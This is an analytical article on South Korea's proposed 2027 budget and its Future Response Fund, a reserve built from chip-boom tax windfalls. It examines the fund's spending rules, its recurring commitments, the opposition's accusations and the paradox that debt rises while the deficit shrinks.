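The People Power Party complained that a fund with such broad purposes was hardly different from the general account. Park Seong-hoon, who led the budget ministry's task force on the fund, did not deny this at a forum in August. He argued that the advantage of a fund was that it could accumulate money, and vice finance minister Jo Yong-beom compared it to a dam.

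Tax revenue fell short of the budget's forecast by 56.4 trillion won in 2023 and by 30.8 trillion in 2024, according to Kim Yong-hoon. The planned reserve could have covered both shortfalls, with about 17 trillion left over. President Lee told the Assembly that he would use it for such shortfalls to avoid cutting spending in a downturn and to limit new borrowing.

A presidential official said in August that using the windfall to reduce debt was "not entirely wrong", but asked what the government would do the year after. The official said that if the windfall did not return, the government would have to issue more than 100 trillion won of bonds. In the same briefing, reported by Moon Jang-won (2026) in *靑 "미래대응기금, 책임 있는 재정운용 위해 조성*, the official expected the fund to work on a horizon of three or four years and did not see it as permanent. It would spread the money from one boom over several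 budgets, rather than work like a pension fund.

The two purposes could conflict in a downturn. The People Power Party counted 122 of the fund's 130 projects as multi-year. If tax revenue fell, ministers would have to decide how much of the reserve to spend on covering the shortfall in the general budget and how much on continuing these projects. The National Assembly Budget Office expected no above-trend revenue from 2029, so the fund might have little new money when they made that decision.

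### Rules for using and investing the reserve

The government submitted a bill creating the fund, along with amendments to existing laws such as the National Finance Act. According to Kim Yong-hoon, the fund would have a general account and four project accounts, ministries would submit annual plans for using its money, and a management board would make the main decisions. The fund could transfer money to other state accounts and funds to stabilise public finances, or support projects in its four areas.

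The government left itself considerable freedom over when to draw on the reserve. Financial News reported in September that the government wanted to use it without a supplementary budget when "policy needs" arose. That term could cover far more than a tax shortfall. Kim Hak-soo of the research institute KDI wanted the law to set clear rules for paying in, investing and withdrawing money. He also wanted the government to estimate how much ready cash it needed and what holding that cash would cost.

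The bills would also give regional projects longer to spend their money. A fund can normally carry money into the following year only if the money is already committed, for example under a signed contract, and the delay was unavoidable. Lee Se-won (2026), in *미래기금 지방 보조사업비 3년간 쓴다*, reports that subsidies in the regional account could be carried over for two years without a prior commitment. A local government could then spend a 2027 subsidy as late as 2029. A budget ministry official said that design work or residents' complaints about a site can delay construction, and that an existing account for regional development had a similar rule.

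The bill would let the fund deposit its reserve with financial institutions or invest it in financial assets, including shares and bonds. The government planned to choose a dedicated agency to manage the money. Hong Woo-hyung, an economist at Dongguk University, objected that the plan amounted to borrowing money to invest in shares and putting citizens' taxes into risky assets. Park Kwang-on (2026) reported Hong's comments in *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만*, after the Assembly passed the budget.

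The bill allowed investment in shares, as Hong said, but did not require it. The government's example used a return of 3.85% a year, below the average of 4.07% it had paid to borrow in October. An investor planning to hold mostly shares would normally assume a higher return, so the example suggests a cautious mix of deposits and bonds.

A group of 52 economists and public finance scholars calculated that, at these two rates, a cautiously invested reserve would earn over 200 billion won a year less than the interest on an equal amount of government debt. The managers could try to close the gap by buying shares, but then they might have to sell at a loss when the government needed cash. Korean shares would be especially unsuitable because Samsung and SK Hynix make up a large part of the stock market, so a slump in chips could reduce the value of the reserve and the government's tax revenue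 at the same time.

Kim Yong-hoon suggests Ireland as a model because it too relies heavily on a few companies. Three corporate groups paid 46% of its corporate tax in 2024, leaving aside a one-off payment connected with Apple. Ireland created two funds that year:

- The Future Ireland Fund saves for long-term costs such as ageing and climate change. The government normally pays in 0.8% of GDP each year until 2035 and cannot withdraw anything before 2041, so the fund can hold a large proportion of shares.
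- The Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund supports government spending in a downturn and can also pay for certain environmental projects from 2026 to 2030. It holds mainly cash, high-quality bonds and other assets that are easy to sell, and the law limits withdrawals.

South Korea's reserve serves a similar purpose to the second Irish fund, but the Korean bill did not separate money for emergencies from money for long-term investment. A stricter rule on what the reserve could hold would have addressed much of Hong's objection.

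### Is the budget really 925 trillion won?

On 4 November, People Power Party members of the Special Committee on Budget and Accounts called the budget "abnormal" and put its real size at about 925 trillion won, according to Seoul Shinmun's *국힘 "'대체불가' 예산 아니라 '대체로 불가'"* (2026). Adding the fund's reserve of 104.4 trillion won to total expenditure of 820.9 trillion won gives 925.3 trillion won.

The 925 trillion won figure is not a sound measure of government spending because it would count money in the reserve twice, once when the government saves it and again when it spends it. Ryu Deok-hyun, the president's fiscal adviser, pointed out that the state still holds the reserve as a financial asset. If the government later withdraws 20 trillion won and spends it, that amount will be included in that year's total expenditure.

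This count also makes comparisons with earlier years misleading. The 925.3 trillion won total is 27% higher than the original 2026 budget of 727.9 trillion, more than twice the official increase of 12.8%. But the 2026 figure excludes the savings of the state's other funds, which a fair comparison would also have to add.

The larger figure is more useful as a rough total of what the government would spend or keep available in the new fund. Ministers could also raise total 2027 spending above the approved amount by using some of the reserve for projects, but the proposed 30% limit on changes would let them add only about 13.6 trillion won without a vote, for a total of 834.5 trillion.

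Only the fund's 45.4 trillion won for projects is part of total expenditure, and it makes up 5.5% of that total. Ra described the fund as about 20% of the budget, which is right if one compares the full 162.3 trillion won with total expenditure. That comparison could lead both supporters and critics to overstate the fund's place in the budget.

### The 30% rule

A fund's operating plan sets an amount for each major item of spending. Once the Assembly has approved the plan, the fund's managers can change each amount by up to 20% in most project funds, and by up to 30% in financial funds, such as those that guarantee loans. Financial News' *Ahead of Review of the 162 Trillion-Won Future Response Fund* (2026) explains that the government proposed a 30% limit for the Future Response Fund. Larger changes would need a new vote in the Assembly.

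Ministers could change about 13.6 trillion won of the 45.4 trillion, but only if they altered every item by the full 30%. If they kept total project spending the same, they could move at most 6.8 trillion won between items, because every increase would need a matching cut. They could, however, use the reserve to increase all the items at once. Lee Se-won also warned that the amount open to change might grow if excess revenue enlarged the fund.

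It is hard to see why the fund needed the higher limit. The Future Response Fund would mainly pay for planned programmes such as housing, grants and AI development, whereas a fund that guarantees loans has uncertain costs because no one can predict how many borrowers will default. Supporters argued that the government must be able to respond to rapid changes in AI and semiconductors. This is a reasonable argument for some of the growth projects, but it has little to do with scholarships or local service centres.

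The People Power Party called the fund a "second budget" outside the Assembly's control. One of its officials told Financial News that even a supplementary budget of 1 trillion won requires a government speech, two rounds of committees and a plenary vote, and asked whether the fund would let ministers bypass these steps. Other critics feared it would become a "standing supplementary budget" (Kwon Gu-seong, 2026, *반도체 세수로 100조+α*). The party had attacked the fund on the same grounds the day after the ministry announced it, calling it a "reservoir by expedient" (Shin Jin-young, 2026, *미래대응기금 두고 여야 충돌*).

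The budget ministry had already used the phrase "second budget" in 1999 for the country's public funds in general, which then handled 171 trillion won a year, more than twice the general account. In *기금제도 개선방안*, the ministry complained that the funds were poorly coordinated with the rest of the state's finances and proposed reducing their number from 75 to 55. A few years later, in *기금관리기본법 개정에 따른 기금제도 개혁 추진*, it planned to let funds change a major item by up to 30% after consulting the ministry. Both the government's 30% limit and the worry about money outside the main budget therefore had precedents.

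Jeon Eun-su, a floor spokeswoman for the Democratic Party, denied that the fund would escape the Assembly's control. She said the government would have to submit an operating plan listing individual projects, which the Assembly would review and vote on in advance. The government would also have to report any later changes promptly to the relevant standing committee and the Special Committee.

Jeon's reply refutes the claim that ministers could spend the whole fund as they liked. It is less convincing about changes below the 30% limit, because the Assembly would hear about them only afterwards. Lawmakers could criticise a change or refuse the project money the following year, but they could not prevent it.

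In its review report on the bills, the Assembly's own finance and planning committee also found that the fund's revenue was unstable, the government had wide discretion and the Assembly had weak control, according to Kwon Gu-seong's *"미래대응기금 세수 변동성 취약* (2026). In September, Lee Hee-kyung's *막대한 세수로 탄생한 미래기금* (2026) had reported broad agreement that the government should save the windfall in some form. It also reported calls for the Assembly to approve any major change in the fund's purpose, a rule that would still let ministers make small adjustments on their own.

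Some in the ruling party also had doubts. In early September, one Democratic Party official defended the 30% limit as normal for financial funds, but said the government still had to explain whether this fund was one. Another expected the Assembly to adjust the rule. By mid-November, Lee Han-eol's *821조 예산 심사 본격화* (2026) reported concern within the party and talk of a lower limit. The Assembly eventually reduced the limit to 20%.

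### The "election fund" accusation

Jeong Jeom-sik, the People Power Party's floor leader, accused the government of saving the money for the next general election, due in April 2028. After Lee's budget speech on 2 November, he asked whether this was a Future Response Fund or an "election response fund". He suggested that if the government did not want to use the 104 trillion won to reduce debt, it must be planning to hand it out just before the vote. Kim Min-ji (2026) reported the accusation in *"혈세낭비 158개 사업 대수술"*.

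Jeong offered no evidence of such a plan, and the reserve has an obvious use in a tax shortfall. But the timing makes the accusation somewhat plausible. The Assembly will vote on the 2028 budget in late 2027, a few months before the election, and the government could propose spending part of the reserve in that budget. Spending on that scale would need the approval of the Assembly, where the Democratic Party has a majority. The reserve would make it easier to pay for a generous election-year budget without more borrowing, although the government could also borrow the money.

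Some lawmakers from the opposition People Power Party had asked for more money for projects in their constituencies that the fund was to finance. In November, while the party was demanding that the Assembly scrap the fund, Jeong told the lawmakers to withdraw those requests.

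## Whether temporary revenue should pay for lasting commitments

The government had enough revenue to carry out its plans in 2027. Critics doubted that it could keep paying for them into the 2030s. Their argument goes like this:

1. The extra tax revenue comes from a boom in memory chips.
2. The boom will end.
3. Much of the new spending recurs every year.
4. Recurring spending is hard to cut.
5. The government will therefore face a gap in its finances when the boom ends.

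The government attributed the extra revenue to chips, and its fiscal plan shows the deficit widening again after 2027. The disagreement was over how much of the new spending was permanent and whether faster economic growth would pay for it.

### How far the revenue depends on chips

Corporate tax made up only 18.6% of national tax revenue in 2024, after weak company results, and 22.6% in 2025. *내년 세수 37%가 법인세* (Lim Ha-eun, 2026) reports that the government expected the share to reach 28.5% in 2026 and 37.1% in 2027. Corporate tax would then bring in more than income tax for the first time in 15 years, according to *내년 법인세 261조원 추정* (Kim Deok-jun, 2026). The 261 trillion won in that headline is probably a slip for 216 trillion, since the official forecast is 216.7 trillion.

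That forecast covers all companies, so it does not show how much Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix would pay. But the government based the increase mainly on higher operating profits at chipmakers, and these two dominate South Korea's chip industry.

The forecast growth of 40.7% in total tax revenue overstates how much revenue would have to rise in 2027, because it is measured against an outdated estimate for 2026. That estimate, 415.4 trillion won, comes from the supplementary budget that the Assembly passed in April 2026. By the end of September, the finance ministry expected to collect 478.6 trillion won that year. Revenue would have to grow by 22% from that level to reach the 584.4 trillion won forecast for 2027, and corporate tax would supply about three-quarters of that growth.

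The timing of corporate tax also makes the 2027 figure fairly safe. Most large companies settle the tax on a year's profits the following spring. They also pay an instalment in August and September based on their first-half results for the current year, as Lee Hyo-jung (2026) explains in *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'*. Much of the revenue for 2027 would therefore come from profits earned in 2026. If chip prices collapsed in the second half of 2027, revenue would fall mainly in 2028.

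### The forecasting record

The government has missed its revenue forecast in every recent year, and not always in the same direction. The table uses Lim Ha-eun's figures.

| Year | Tax revenue compared with the forecast (trillion won) | Forecast used |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −56.4 | Original budget |
| 2024 | −30.8 | Original budget |
| 2025 | −8.5 | Original budget |
| 2026 (September estimate) | +63.2 | Supplementary budget |

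Corporate tax caused nearly half of the revenue shortfall in 2023 and 2024, and more than half of the excess in 2026. The government's forecast was more accurate in 2025, after it cut the figure by 10.3 trillion won during the year. It collected 1.8 trillion won more than the revised forecast.

The revenue estimates for 2026 and 2027 also rose quickly. In June, Kim Gi-seok projected in *반도체·증시 호황에 초과 세수* (2026) that 2026 revenue would exceed the supplementary budget by about 16 trillion won, based on receipts to date. That was a quarter of the ministry's September figure. The original forecast for 2027 was 412 trillion won. Budget minister Park Hong-geun raised it to more than 500 trillion in July, according to Financial News' *Park Hong-keun* (2026), and the cabinet approved 584.4 trillion seven weeks later.

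Finance minister Lee Hyung-il told lawmakers on 6 October that the AI model his ministry used for the spring forecast had failed to predict the boom. The model estimates companies' operating profits so that the ministry doesn't have to wait for their published accounts.

The 2026 revenue estimate was 15.2% above the forecast. If 2027 revenue fell short of its forecast by the same percentage, the gap would be about 89 trillion won. The government's planned reserve of 104.4 trillion won could cover that once, but little would be left for the following year.

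### How long the boom might last

The government expected the chip boom to continue for another year or two, an assumption that Financial News' *Fiscal spending to top 1,000 trillion won by 2030* (2026) called optimistic. But its fiscal plan for 2026 to 2030 projects no slump in tax revenue afterwards. The tax burden, which here seems to include social security contributions, rises from 25% of GDP in 2026 to 29.8% in 2027 and then stays in the 29% range until 2030.

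After its last peak, tax revenue took four years to set a new record. It reached 395.9 trillion won in 2022, fell well short of the budget for the next two years, and was still only 373.9 trillion in 2025. AI could keep demand for memory chips high for longer this time, but a government that plans on no fall at all leaves itself little margin.

Critics often cited a forecast by the National Assembly Budget Office. Lim Yong-woo (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만*, reports that the office expected 167.8 trillion won of above-trend revenue in 2027, more than the government's forecast of 158.5 trillion. It expected more in 2028, but none in 2029 or 2030. Edaily's *미래기금 지속가능성 없다?* (2026) took this as a reason to doubt that the Future Response Fund could last, and Korea Pro's *South Korea's 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) warned that "tax windfalls may disappear from 2029 onward".

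The forecast is easy to misread, because above-trend revenue can disappear without any fall in tax revenue. The ministry measures it against the average growth of actual receipts over the past ten years. When officials draft a budget, the latest full year of receipts is two years before the budget year. If the trend line starts there, it will start from boom-level receipts by 2029. A rough calculation for all national taxes, with trend growth of 5% a year, shows the effect:

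| Budget year | Latest full year of receipts | Receipts in that year (trillion won) | Trend value for the budget year (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2025 | 373.9 | 412 |
| 2028 | 2026 | 478.6 (estimate) | 528 |
| 2029 | 2027 | 584.4 (forecast) | 644 |

The forecast for 2027 is 172 trillion won above the trend value in the table. This is close to the official figures, which cover slightly fewer taxes, so the calculation is probably about right. In 2028, some revenue would still be above trend even if receipts fell by 9% from their 2027 level. In 2029, receipts would have to be 10% higher than in 2027 before the fund received anything. The actual threshold would be even higher, because the boom years would also raise the ten-year average.

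The government's own plan barely meets that requirement, if at all. It projects that tax revenue will grow by an average of 13.4% a year from 2026 to 2030, but most of that growth comes in 2027. Revenue would reach between 645 and 690 trillion won in 2030, depending on which 2026 budget is used as the baseline.

So the Budget Office's result is compatible with two situations. If revenue levels off at its new height, the fund loses its main income, but the general account still collects far more tax than before the boom and could take over the fund's programmes. The critics' argument depends on the other situation, a slump in chip profits, in which the fund gets nothing new and the general account also has less money.

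### Which spending recurs

The Budget Office also found that 46.7% of the fund's project spending would go to programmes that recur every year, as Kim Min-ji reported in November. The People Power Party instead cited a count of 122 multi-year projects out of 130.

A multi-year project needs money in more than one annual budget, but it may still have an end. For example, the government planned to support the southwestern chip cluster for four years, after which it should need much less public money. A permanent programme continues until someone decides to stop it. Most construction and research takes more than a year, so an investment fund would be expected to have many multi-year projects. The 46.7% figure is therefore much better evidence for the critics than the 122 projects.

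Some one-time payments are lasting commitments for the government. The fund was to pay grants for marriage and childbirth, which a family might receive only once, but there are new marriages and births every year. A People Power Party member of the finance and planning committee accepted one-time payments but objected to monthly ones, according to Financial News' *6 Trillion Won in Cash-Like Support Programs Included in Future Response Fund* (2026). Monthly payments usually cost more, but one-time grant programs can last just as long.

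Spending on services can recur too. The fund's education account included 526.9 billion won to improve the ratio of teachers to children in childcare, and more teachers mean more salaries to pay every year. The committee's expert staff agreed that childcare needed improvement, but Yeo Dong-jun reports that they saw this spending as regular operating support, similar to programmes in an existing childcare account.

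About 40% of the fund's project money was for programmes moved from elsewhere in the budget, so South Korea had been paying for some of these recurring commitments before the boom. Moving them creates a different risk, because the government can spend the money saved in the general account on something else and then has to find it again when the fund runs out.

Ministries seem to have faced little resistance when they asked for money from the fund. Lee Hyo-jung reports that 125 of its 131 spending projects received at least as much as the ministry responsible had requested. The budget ministry also did not estimate the projects' later costs. According to Lee Se-won, it said in papers for the fund's bill that new and expanded projects would need more money but that it could not yet make a reasonable forecast. Because almost half of the spending is due to recur, the Assembly needed at least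 a range of estimates.

### How long the reserve could pay

The government planned to spend 45.4 trillion won on the fund's projects in 2027, and 46.7% of that is about 21 trillion won. A reserve of 104.4 trillion won could cover that amount each year for about five years if the fund received no new income and used the reserve for nothing else. Investment returns of 3.85%, the rate in the government's example, would add roughly half a year, but not if the programmes' costs grew at the same rate.

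Other assumptions shorten the period considerably:

- If the government kept all the projects going at 45.4 trillion won a year, the reserve would last a little over two years.
- If it first had to cover a tax shortfall as large as that of 2023, the remaining 48 trillion would pay for the recurring programmes alone for a little over two years.

The government intended the reserve mainly for tax shortfalls, so the second case is more realistic than the five-year figure. But the Budget Office expected more above-trend revenue in 2028, so the government might not need to draw on the reserve for these programmes until 2029.

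The Assembly's final budget has 39 trillion won for projects and a reserve of 129.2 trillion. With the same recurring share, the reserve would last about seven years instead of five. This improvement is partly only on paper, because the Assembly moved several programmes, including a child allowance and the marriage and childbirth grants, from the fund to the general account, and the state still has to pay for them. The recurring share of what remains in the fund is probably lower than 46.7%. The Assembly also used the reserve to pay for its net spending increase of 4.1 trillion won, and Lim Yong-woo notes that the increases included childcare fees and allowances that will need money every year.

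The fund is only a small part of the problem. Its recurring projects would cost 2.6% of total expenditure in the government's proposal, while mandatory spending, which the law requires, already makes up more than half of the budget. The government expected mandatory spending to grow by 8.5% a year and reach up to 53.5% of total expenditure by 2030, or about 540 trillion won. The increase from 2026 would be roughly 150 trillion won, seven times the yearly cost of the fund's recurring projects.

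Much of this growth would happen without the chip boom. Lee Young-sook of the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, a state research institute, told Financial News that the need for long-term care would rise steeply as more people passed the age of 75. Total expenditure would grow by 9% in 2028, 7% in 2029 and 5% in 2030. Lee Hee-kyung (2026) points out in *'관리재정수지' 적자 줄었지만* that the managed deficit would start to widen again in 2028. Under the fiscal plan, it would reach about 100 trillion won by 2030. The critics are right that there will be a gap, since the government forecast one even without a slump, but the fund's recurring projects would account for only about a fifth of it.

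### The central bank governor's warning

The critics' most quoted line comes from Shin Hyun-song, governor of the Bank of Korea, who said that lasting spending based on temporary revenue raises doubts about sustainability (Kim Byeo-ri and Yu Hye-rim, 2026, *신현송 총재 "일시적 재원으로 지출 지속되면 지속가능성 우려"*). He was speaking at a press conference on 22 October, after the central bank's interest rate decision, in response to concerns that the government was stimulating the economy while the bank was trying to restrain prices.

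Yoon Geum-ju (2026), in *"재정지출 되돌리기 어렵다"*, reports more of Shin's answer. He said that once spending becomes continuous, many items can no longer be undone, and that governments find it very hard when they later try. He wanted officials to consider how easily they could reverse a programme when designing it, especially if its funding was temporary. He also called on the Assembly to examine the budget strictly. Jeon Min (2026), in *반도체 세수 활용 논쟁 속*, treated that call as an intervention in the dispute over the chip revenue.

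But Shin did not reject the budget. He thought that government spending had a fairly small effect on prices and that its long-term benefits as investment also mattered. But *정부는 돈풀고 한은은 빗장* (Jung Sang-kyun, 2026) quotes him as saying that expansionary spending can add to price pressure in the short term. On 1 November, Choi Bo-yoon, the People Power Party's chief spokeswoman, cited Shin's remarks about temporary revenue and strict review in her statement against the budget, as Ra Chang-hyun reported. She left out his point about investment.

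Shin's test is more useful than a simple choice between spending and saving, because it separates programmes that are combined in the headline totals. The government can decide not to buy more processors next year without anyone losing an income, but it is much harder to take away an allowance that families budget around. A power line is irreversible once built, but most of its cost comes at the start.

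Governments do sometimes end programmes, and Lee's government said it had abolished about 2,100 for 2027. But the cuts that follow a revenue shock tend to be less orderly. According to Edaily's *정부, 세수 펑크에* (2026), the previous government dealt with the shortfalls of 2023 and 2024 by taking about 32 trillion won from other public funds without going back to the Assembly. It also cut more than 10 trillion won from the local allocation tax without first consulting local governments, some of which reduced services for residents or issued more bonds.

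That episode supports both sides. It shows what can happen when a government makes commitments its revenue cannot support, and is also a good argument for a reserve large enough to make such transfers and cuts unnecessary.

### What the experts told the Assembly

At the Special Committee's hearing on 30 October, Woo Seok-jin argued for early investment in infrastructure and skills. Yang Jun-mo criticised the fund's purpose as unclear and said the government should not treat money from a boom as permanent revenue. He wanted the government to prepare for the future by reducing debt and putting its finances in order.

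Woo and Yang disagree less than the party lines suggest. Woo was defending projects that relieve bottlenecks, many of which are temporary. Yang's point about permanent revenue applies most strongly to programmes that continue indefinitely. A government could accept both arguments if it used the windfall to build substations and repay debt, and paid for allowances out of ordinary taxes.

Park Myung-ho, an economist at Hongik University, had made a similar recommendation at a forum in August, although he proposed a crisis reserve, whereas Yang wanted less debt. He argued that the extra revenue might not last and that the government should not use it for welfare and other spending that is hard to cut. Democratic Party lawmakers organised the forum, where Park was the keynote speaker, so the ruling party had heard his advice before the cabinet approved the budget. Financial News reported that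 the budget ministry also talked at the forum about using the money for "productive spending and capital spending". Nearly half of the fund's project money still went to recurring programmes.

The lawmakers at the October hearing disagreed more than the experts did. Kwon Gu-seong (2026) reports in *여야, 예결위서 미래대응기금 공방* that the opposition and some of the experts wanted to scrap the fund. Jung Tae-ho, the Democratic Party's lead member on the committee, replied that the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had praised the fund as a good way to combine fiscal and monetary policy. Jung also blamed the previous government's austerity for weakening the economy and adding to the debt.

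Jung was quoting selectively too. Yeo Dong-jun reports that the IMF welcomed the fund as a buffer against falling tax revenue, but warned that using volatile revenue for permanent or fixed spending could be risky. The praise applies to the 104.4 trillion won reserve, and the warning applies to part of the 45.4 trillion won for projects.

### Whether growth would pay the bill

The government's main reply was that the spending would raise potential growth. In the legislation, it defined the fund's purpose as support for young people, growth engines, regions, and education "aimed at raising the nation's potential growth rate". A permanently larger economy would produce permanently higher tax revenue, which could fund the programmes after the temporary money runs out.

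The government presented faster growth as an aim but did not say how much of it the fund would produce. Official forecasts imply a GDP of about 3,150 trillion won in 2027, of which national taxes would take 18.6%. By a rough calculation, the economy would have to be about 114 trillion won (3.6%) larger than otherwise to bring in another 21 trillion won a year at that rate. The fund would have to add half a percentage point to annual growth for about seven years to achieve this.

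That may be possible for a country investing heavily in AI, but it is a lot to expect from these projects. Only 31% of the project money was for growth engines, and even that part included electricity discounts. Education and childcare can also raise growth by improving skills and letting more parents work, but they may take decades to increase tax revenue.

Shin was not very worried about prices because he thought South Korea's fiscal multiplier, the amount of output that each won of government spending adds, was low. Spending with a low multiplier adds little to demand, so it puts little pressure on prices but also does little for short-term growth. The government's case therefore depends on the long-term effects of investment, and the reserve might run out before they arrive.

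## Whether the deficit and the debt are rising or falling

Lee told the Assembly on 2 November that the 2027 budget would reduce the managed deficit from 3.9% of GDP to 0.1%, and national debt from 51.6% of GDP to 48.3%. The People Power Party answered that the debt would grow by 107 trillion won, from 1,412.8 trillion to 1,519.8 trillion. Kim Min-ji reports both sides' figures, which all come from official forecasts. Some articles put the increase at 106 trillion won because they start from the debt forecast in the original 2026 budget, which was slightly higher than the one in April's supplementary budget.

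In September, Democratic Party floor leader Han Byung-do pointed out that GDP was growing faster than the debt. He accused the opposition of "looking only at the numbers they want to see", in Financial News' translation, and of hiding how much the economy's capacity to handle debt had grown. Faster GDP growth explains why the debt-to-GDP ratio is falling, but not why a government with almost no deficit would borrow more than 100 trillion won.

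### Why the debt grows without a deficit

Tax money that goes into the Future Response Fund's reserve counts as revenue but not as spending, so saving it does not widen the managed deficit. But the general account cannot use that money, so it borrows to pay for its programmes.

According to a National Assembly Budget Office analysis reported in Yeo Dong-jun (2026), *미래기금 103조 쌓고 국채로 100조 빌린다*, the general account would borrow 100.1 trillion won from the Public Capital Management Fund, which sells treasury bonds to raise money for the rest of the government. The Future Response Fund would meanwhile keep a reserve of 104.4 trillion. It would lend 1 trillion of this to the Public Capital Management Fund and place the other 103.4 trillion with financial institutions.

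The increase in the debt should therefore be close to the managed deficit plus the savings held outside the government:

- Managed deficit: 3 to 4 trillion won
- Savings placed with financial institutions: 103.4 trillion won
- Total: about 107 trillion won

This matches the forecast increase, so the reserve accounts for nearly all of the new debt. The closeness of the match is partly a coincidence, because other state funds also gain and lose money during the year. Net sales of treasury bonds come to only 96.3 trillion won, and the remaining 10 trillion or so presumably comes from other borrowing included in the total, such as local government debt.

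Park Jun-woo, an analyst at Hana Securities, said money can build up in the fund even when the budget is in deficit, because the formula for paying into it ignores what the government spends (Lee Kang, 2026, *지출 93조·기금 104조 다 늘렸다*).

### The outdated ratio for 2026

Dividing each year's debt by the debt-to-GDP ratio in the government's comparison gives a GDP of 2,738 trillion won for 2026 and 3,147 trillion won for 2027. That would mean growth of 15% in one year before adjusting for inflation, far above any official forecast.

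The 51.6% figure is old. Digital Today gives the same ratio for 2026 from the September 2025 fiscal plan, which the government wrote before the chip boom raised its GDP forecasts. By April 2026, the official figure for 2026 debt, updated after the supplementary budget, was 50.6% of GDP, according to Particle.news' *South Korea's Debt Burden Is On Track to Near 60% of GDP*.

Even that ratio was probably too high by the autumn. National debt was 1,304.5 trillion won at the end of 2025, or 49% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about 2,660 trillion won. GDP would have to grow by nearly 9% a year to reach 3,147 trillion won in 2027. If growth is the same in both years, GDP in 2026 is about 2,890 trillion won.

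| Basis for the 2026 ratio | GDP in 2026 (trillion won) | Debt in 2026 (% of GDP) | Fall to 48.3% in 2027 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of September 2025 | 2,740 | 51.6 | 3.3 |
| Supplementary budget of April 2026 | 2,790 | 50.6 | 2.3 |
| Steady growth from 2025 to 2027 | 2,890 | 48.8 | 0.5 |

The last row is only an estimate, but it suggests the debt ratio would hardly change in 2027. Most of the improvement Lee announced had already happened in 2026, when GDP turned out larger than expected.

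The comparison of deficits has the same weakness. The 3.9% for 2026 is a budget figure, and by the end of September the finance ministry expected 63.2 trillion won more tax revenue than the supplementary budget had assumed. If the government spent none of it in 2026, that year's managed deficit would be about 44 trillion won, or around 1.5% of GDP, instead of 107.6 trillion. The deficit would still shrink in 2027, but by much less than in the official comparison.

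### Where the windfall went

Comparing the 2027 proposal with the September 2025 plan also shows how little of the windfall went to reducing debt. The table gives the forecasts for 2027 from both. The older plan's debt figures come from Asia Business Daily's *National Debt to Exceed 1,400 Trillion Won Next Year* (2025), and the tax figure is the original forecast that the budget minister cited in July.

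| Forecast for 2027 | Earlier forecast | 2027 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue (trillion won) | 412 | 584.4 |
| National debt (trillion won) | 1,532.5 | 1,519.8 |
| National debt (% of GDP) | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The government expected 172 trillion won more in taxes, but its debt forecast fell by only 13 trillion, almost exactly the 12.5 trillion it had assigned to reducing bond issues. Another 104 trillion went into the reserve. Most of the remaining 55 trillion or so must have paid for higher spending.

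The debt ratio still fell by 5.5 percentage points between the two forecasts. About 5 points of this came from the larger GDP and less than half a point from lower debt. A larger economy makes debt easier to carry, as Han said, but chip prices raised GDP as well as tax revenue, so a slump in chip prices would lower both. If GDP in 2027 were 5% below the forecast, the same debt would be 50.8% of GDP.

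### Borrowing in order to save

The People Power Party wanted the government to use the whole reserve to sell fewer bonds. Several economists outside both parties' negotiating teams made similar arguments. Hwang Sung-hyun of Incheon National University said that a government with plentiful tax revenue could hold back some spending and either repay debt or save the money. He objected that this government was increasing its debt to build up savings. Park Kwang-on reported his comments the day after the budget passed.

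Kim Woo-cheol, a tax scholar at the University of Seoul, told Lee Kang that the plan was like drawing money from an overdraft in advance and paying interest on it until it was needed. In December he also criticised a provision that lets the government repay bonds from the reserve. He said repaying debt with savings from a surplus would make sense, but the government would be borrowing money, putting it in the fund and then using it to repay what it had borrowed.

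Using the full 104.4 trillion won would have lowered the 2027 debt to 1,415.4 trillion won, or 45% of GDP. That would still have been about 3 trillion won more than in 2026, so none of the existing debt would have been repaid. To shrink the debt, the government would also have had to spend less. The People Power Party was demanding spending cuts of at least 30 trillion won, but according to Kim Min-ji it had not decided how to split that money between debt and its own programmes. If all of it went towards debt, the ratio would be 44%.

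National debt is a gross figure, and the choice between saving and repaying looks different in net terms. Subtracting the reserve from the debt in the government's proposal also gives 1,415.4 trillion won, or 45% of GDP. On this measure the two sides' plans for the reserve leave the state equally indebted. (A full measure of net debt would subtract the state's other financial assets too.)

Counting the reserve also makes the government's record look better than the gross debt ratio does. Debt minus the reserve would fall by almost 4 percentage points from an estimated 48.8% in 2026. Lee's claimed improvement of 3.3 points was therefore about the right size, although his own figures did not show it properly. The improvement lasts only as long as the government keeps the reserve.

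### What the reserve costs

Gross debt still matters because the government pays interest on all of it. Yeo reports that the average cost of selling treasury bonds rose from 2.66% in 2025 to 3.76% in the first nine months of 2026, and reached 4.25% in September. The reserve's minimum target return was about 3.8%. At September's borrowing cost and that return, the government would lose about 470 billion won a year by holding the reserve instead of borrowing less. This is about twice the loss that the 52 economists calculated from a narrower gap between the two rates.

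The Budget Office calculated that using 30 trillion won of the reserve to reduce bond sales would save 1.23 trillion won of interest a year, at the 4.1% rate assumed in the budget. But the fund would lose the 3.8% it earns on that money, or 1.14 trillion won a year, so the net saving would be only about 90 billion won.

Even a loss of 470 billion won is less than 0.06% of total expenditure, a fairly low price for insurance against a collapse in revenue. The loss could be much higher if the managers invested badly. Kim Woo-cheol's overdraft comparison is accurate about the interest, but someone who draws the money early still has it if the bank later lowers the limit.

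Putting the windfall in a reserve instead of using it to borrow less makes little difference to the state's net debt, but it gives ministers more control over the money. A government that had borrowed less could borrow again in a recession, but the Assembly would have to approve the bonds. With the reserve, ministers already have the money and could use some of it without another vote. This may be why both parties cared so much about the choice.

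The Budget Office suggested two ways to reduce bond sales. The Future Response Fund could transfer money to the general account, but that money would then be gone when tax revenue fell. Or it could lend more to the Public Capital Management Fund, which would then need to sell fewer bonds to investors. The Future Response Fund could get this money back later, but a large withdrawal would need planning because the government would have to sell bonds to raise the cash.

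The office wanted the ministries to work out how much cash they needed for emergencies and use the rest to cut bond sales. Using 30 trillion won, the office's example, would still have left the reserve with over 74 trillion, more than the tax shortfall of 2023. The Assembly cut net bond sales by only another 5 trillion won, as Kim Hyun-gu (2026) reports in *국채 발행 17.5조 줄인다지만*.

### The government's case for keeping cash

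In July, budget minister Park Hong-geun called the windfall a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said, in Financial News' translation, "We cannot spend this precious revenue carelessly all at once." Lee wanted to save much of it for a downturn.

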